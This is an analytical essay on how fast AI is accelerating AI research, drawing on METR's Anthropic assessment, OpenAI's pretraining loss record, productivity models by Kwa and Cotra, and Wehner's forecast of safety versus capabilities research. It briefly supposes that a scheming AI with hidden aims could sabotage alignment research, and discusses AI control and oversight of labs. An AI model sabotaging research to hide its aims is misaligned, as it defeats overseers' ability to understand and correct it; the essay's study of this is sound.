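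In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the data from internal models can't be explained by a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, although the data from released models could be. He also points out that the well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but research also uses compute for small experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI, summarizes an argument that these experiments deserve much of the credit. It relies on a formula of Greenblatt's:

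research progress = (labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, a sensible company gives them *K* times as much compute to test their ideas. Labor then gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%, which cuts AI's share from 80% to 44%. The weak assumption here is that extra compute never gets more expensive. AI would keep its 80% share if each doubling of compute raised its marginal cost about 2.5-fold, which seems possible when chips are scarce.

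The relative speed-up depends less on the credit than on where the extra compute comes from. If a company takes it from safety researchers, *b* rises and *a* falls. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have come closer to measuring *a* than anything else in the assessment. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

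Readers can't check the main conclusion either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up other developers. METR used its right to disclose that there were redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. These are good practices, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment.

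A company's public statements may be a worse guide. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models.

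### A bend in OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, provides a different kind of evidence. It reports how well 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text after pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text. It gives each model's log-perplexity, another name for the loss, on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each token.

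In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss record, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it.

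Putting *b* = 7 into the model would be a mistake. The early line is nearly flat, so any real progress looks large beside it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years through later stages of training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The record may also not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and the held-out sample is small.

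The bend has a plausible explanation that gives AI no special role. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Fixing the problem would have let OpenAI use, within a few months, two years of ordinary human findings and a backlog of unused computing power. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that any other explanation has to account for the bend better than this one does.

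The two fitted lines add up to a fall of about 0.19 from late 2022 to November 2026, or 0.047 a year. If OpenAI's researchers made steady progress all along and the company only put it to use in 2026, then 0.047 was roughly the true rate throughout, and there was no acceleration. The truth is probably somewhere between no acceleration and a sevenfold speed-up, and more data from the same company would narrow the range. If stored-up findings caused the bend, the rate should drop back once OpenAI has used them.

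OpenAI's loss breaks its trend, but two indices of overall capability don't break theirs. In a December 5 note, METR tentatively suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but adds that it doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributes afterwards.

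### From more code to more research

Numbers larger than 2 are easy to find. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has worked out what this might mean for research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as thinking and writing, and that AI helps only with the code. In the simplest version,

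research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5.

Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much output. Amdahl's law would give at most twice as much, because it applies to a fixed project. In Kwa's model, researchers can also take on projects that use more code.

The result depends surprisingly little on how well code can replace other work. If the two were needed in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, because it would free only half of researchers' time for the other work. An eightfold increase in code rules out fixed proportions. If code could easily replace other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and part of the eightfold increase would come from the extra hours.

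Research also needs compute. Kwa applies Greenblatt's formula, under which researchers who become 2.8 times as productive with the same compute make progress only 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. An eightfold increase in code therefore makes progress less than twice as fast.

Each line of code may also be worth less than before. In a small METR study, programmers with AI help wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task, although the uncertainty was large. If that applies at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and researchers are about 2.1 times as productive. One of Kwa's colleagues suspects that much of the new code also has very little value, which would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code and make researchers only 1.6 times as productive. On the other hand, Kwa leaves out any help AI gives with thinking or writing.

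Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the opposite direction, from a doubling of capabilities progress to how much AI must be helping researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic assessment. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If total growth doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress has to triple. If compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast as before.

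Improving algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't change, labor has to grow by the square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast, which implies that researchers get four to nine times as much done. The labor multiple may be closer to ten by now, because the easiest discoveries are made first and each new one takes more work.

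Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models, which fits Cotra's estimate. But self-reports have been badly wrong before. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Cotra's and Kwa's estimates don't conflict directly, because Kwa's estimate is for an earlier period and covers only coding.

In both calculations, a large gain for researchers becomes a much smaller gain in capabilities, because the supply of compute doesn't speed up with them. Deep learning science may have an advantage here, since its experiments are often small. But agents would have to help its researchers nearly as much as they help capabilities researchers, and nobody has measured that yet.

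### Which kinds of research speed up first

The available forecasts of *a* against *b* are informal. Wehner's, based on about a week's work, covers ten areas of AI research, five concerned with safety and five with capabilities, and asks in which order AI will make progress in them ten times as fast as today. Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors:

- how long the typical task takes
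- how far progress depends on engineering rather than new insights
- how much data there is for agents to learn from
- how clear and quick the feedback is
- how little the work depends on large amounts of compute
- how strong the economic incentive is
- how much harm a scheming AI could do to the research

The overall score is a weighted sum. If *x*₁ to *x*₇ are an area's scores and *w*₁ to *w*₇ are the weights, it is

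*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇*x*₇.

Most capabilities areas scored higher than the safety areas. Scaffolding for agents and more efficient training scored highest, because their results are easy to check and worth a lot of money. Among the safety areas, Wehner expects dangerous-capability testing and AI control, the study of how to get safe work out of models that may be untrustworthy, to speed up relatively early. Alignment theory scored lowest. Five factors favored capabilities, task length was neutral, and only the need for compute favored safety.

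Wehner chose the weights and scores by personal judgment and is quite unsure of them. Wehner also treats the factors as separate, though they may not be. An area with excellent feedback but no compute to run experiments would get a middling score, even though it might not speed up at all. A commenter objected that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs little taste. The transformer architecture, for example, came from an idea that hill-climbing might not have produced.

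Better algorithms for pretraining were the one exception among the capabilities areas. Wehner expected work on them to speed up late, because testing them takes so much compute. OpenAI's loss record casts doubt on this, since pretraining is where progress has sped up most visibly. But OpenAI may have been catching up on two years of human research, in which case AI need not have sped up the search for new algorithms. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

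### Where deep learning science might fall

Wehner didn't score deep learning science as a separate area. The placements below are a rough illustration, based on what agents have managed so far, and are not part of Wehner's forecast.

| Factor | Favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | Neither | A grokking run takes minutes, but making sense of the results can take months |
| Engineering or insight | Capabilities | Choosing a phenomenon and explaining it are the hard steps |
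| Data | Neither | Much of the science is public, with code, while companies have large private records of capabilities experiments |
| Feedback | Capabilities | Lower loss is a ready score, and explanations can at best be scored on their predictions |
| Compute | The science | A thousand runs of a tiny network cost a few dollars |
| Economic incentive | Capabilities | Customers pay for better models, and only some explanations lead to them |
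| Scheming | Capabilities, slightly | An AI with hidden aims would have more reason to sabotage research that might expose them |

Deep learning science seems to compare better with capabilities research than alignment theory does, but a simple count of the factors still favors capabilities. That count could mislead, because a large enough advantage in compute might outweigh the other factors. Greenblatt's formula gives a way to estimate how large the advantage would have to be.

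Suppose AI makes capabilities researchers four times as productive and nobody gets more compute. If labor has a weight of 0.55, capabilities research speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.1. If small experiments raise the weight of labor to 0.8 in deep learning science, the same help speeds up the science by a factor of 4^0.8, or 3.0. The science then speeds up 1.4 times as much as capabilities research.

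If agents' poor judgment means that the science's researchers become only twice as productive, the science speeds up 1.7 times and falls behind capabilities research. The two fields speed up equally when AI makes the science's researchers about 2.6 times as productive. So the science could keep pace even if agents were considerably less helpful there than in capabilities research.

The 0.8 figure is a guess, and it is plausible only for small networks. Experiments on large models need as much compute as capabilities research does, so labor would count for 0.55 there too. The science would then speed up as much as capabilities research only if agents were as useful to scientists as to capabilities researchers. This is a problem for alignment, which depends mostly on what happens in large models.

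Diminishing returns might slow capabilities research somewhat more than deep learning science. Capabilities research has far more money and people, so it may use up its easy discoveries sooner. But nobody knows how many easy discoveries the science has left, and agents have so far found few new ones.

### Findings that help both

Raising *a* may also raise *b*. Pachocki describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from one simple and poorly understood process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. Understanding this process better is a natural way to improve it. A theory of how data and settings shape a network could help alignment researchers predict how a model will behave and help engineers train a stronger model with less tuning. For example, μP came from the theory of wide networks and now saves developers compute.

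More science still gets done before the level arrives if *b* rises by a smaller proportion than *a*. If T = 10 and *a* = *b* = 2, the level arrives after five years, with ten years' worth of science done. If better agents raise *a* to 4 and their findings raise *b* to 2.5, the level arrives after four years, with 16 years' worth of science done. If the findings raise *b* to 4 as well, the total is again ten years' worth, and everyone else has only two and a half years to prepare.

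Capabilities research may speed up less, because researchers can often improve a model by testing changes and keeping the ones that help, without knowing why they work. Many of the gains that a theory promises would therefore arrive without it. Knowing the circle algorithm for modular addition, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better chatbot. An engineer who already uses weight decay gains little from an explanation of why it helps, but an alignment researcher might use that explanation to predict when a network will change how it computes its answers.

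But harmless findings of this kind are often the ones that Jeffares and van der Schaar consider least useful. A good theory of how training data shapes the behavior of large models would help alignment researchers, and very probably developers for the same reason. Choosing only projects that can't advance capabilities could therefore limit alignment researchers to the less important parts of the field.

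Companies have good commercial reasons to keep such valuable findings private. Anthropic redacted material on algorithmic progress from METR's report, and Pachocki says that OpenAI thought hard about publishing even its loss figures because they show competitors where it stands. Secrecy keeps a discovery from speeding up a company's rivals, but it also keeps the discovery from outside alignment researchers and anyone who might try to replicate it. A discovery that never leaves a company's capabilities team raises *b* but not *a*.

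Agents could make this worse, because more of the field's findings may come from whoever can afford to run the most agents. A company could share sensitive results with safety researchers under an agreement, as Anthropic did with METR. But the rest of the field would see only redacted results, so they would have to take those researchers' word for what they saw and couldn't build much on the work.

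### Ways to favor the science

Wehner suggests that a company use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. The benefit depends on how much each new model speeds up research. Suppose a company has a new model every four months, and each one makes research 25% faster. A one-month head start would then raise the speed of safety research relative to capabilities research by only about 5%. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the gain would be about 14%. Rival companies that didn't wait would reduce the benefit.

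Reserving compute for deep learning science could do more. Suppose a company raises the science's share of its research compute from 5% to 10%, and capabilities research gets the rest. If the speed of both scales with compute to the power of 0.45, the science speeds up by 37% and capabilities research slows by about 2%, so the relative speed-up rises by 40%. If the exponent for the science is only 0.2, because its experiments are small, the relative speed-up rises by about 18%. The extra compute would therefore help most in work on large models, where experiments and their replications need a lot of compute.

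Outsiders would need to check that a company kept such a promise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well people oversee that work. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. That would partly replace the check that Anthropic dropped during METR's assessment, if the evaluators can see how staff decide what counts as safety work. Otherwise, a company could meet its target by relabeling ordinary work on training as safety work.

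Researchers outside the companies can also help improve feedback, the area where Wehner thinks safety research lags furthest behind. In deep learning science, they could hold public contests to predict the results of training runs. Wehner also recommends writing detailed project proposals for agents to carry out, and publishing notes and failed experiments for agents to learn from. Failed experiments seem especially useful because journals rarely publish them and agents give up on ideas too easily. The same materials might teach agents to do capabilities research, a risk Wehner accepts because the benefit to safety should be larger.

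All of these measures are meant to raise the ratio, but none guarantees that it will be high enough. Pachocki has proposed tying capabilities to understanding directly. As Kaplan describes the plan, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other metrics, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a certain milestone. If every developer kept that promise, slow progress in the science would delay the next models, so the science would not fall behind them.

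Loss alone would be a poor limit. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss would have done little to hold OpenAI back before GPT-5.3, even though its models improved enormously in that time. The milestones are a harder problem, because developers would have to agree on what counts as understanding a model. Deep learning science has only partial measures of this so far, such as how well a formula predicts the delay before a small network groks.
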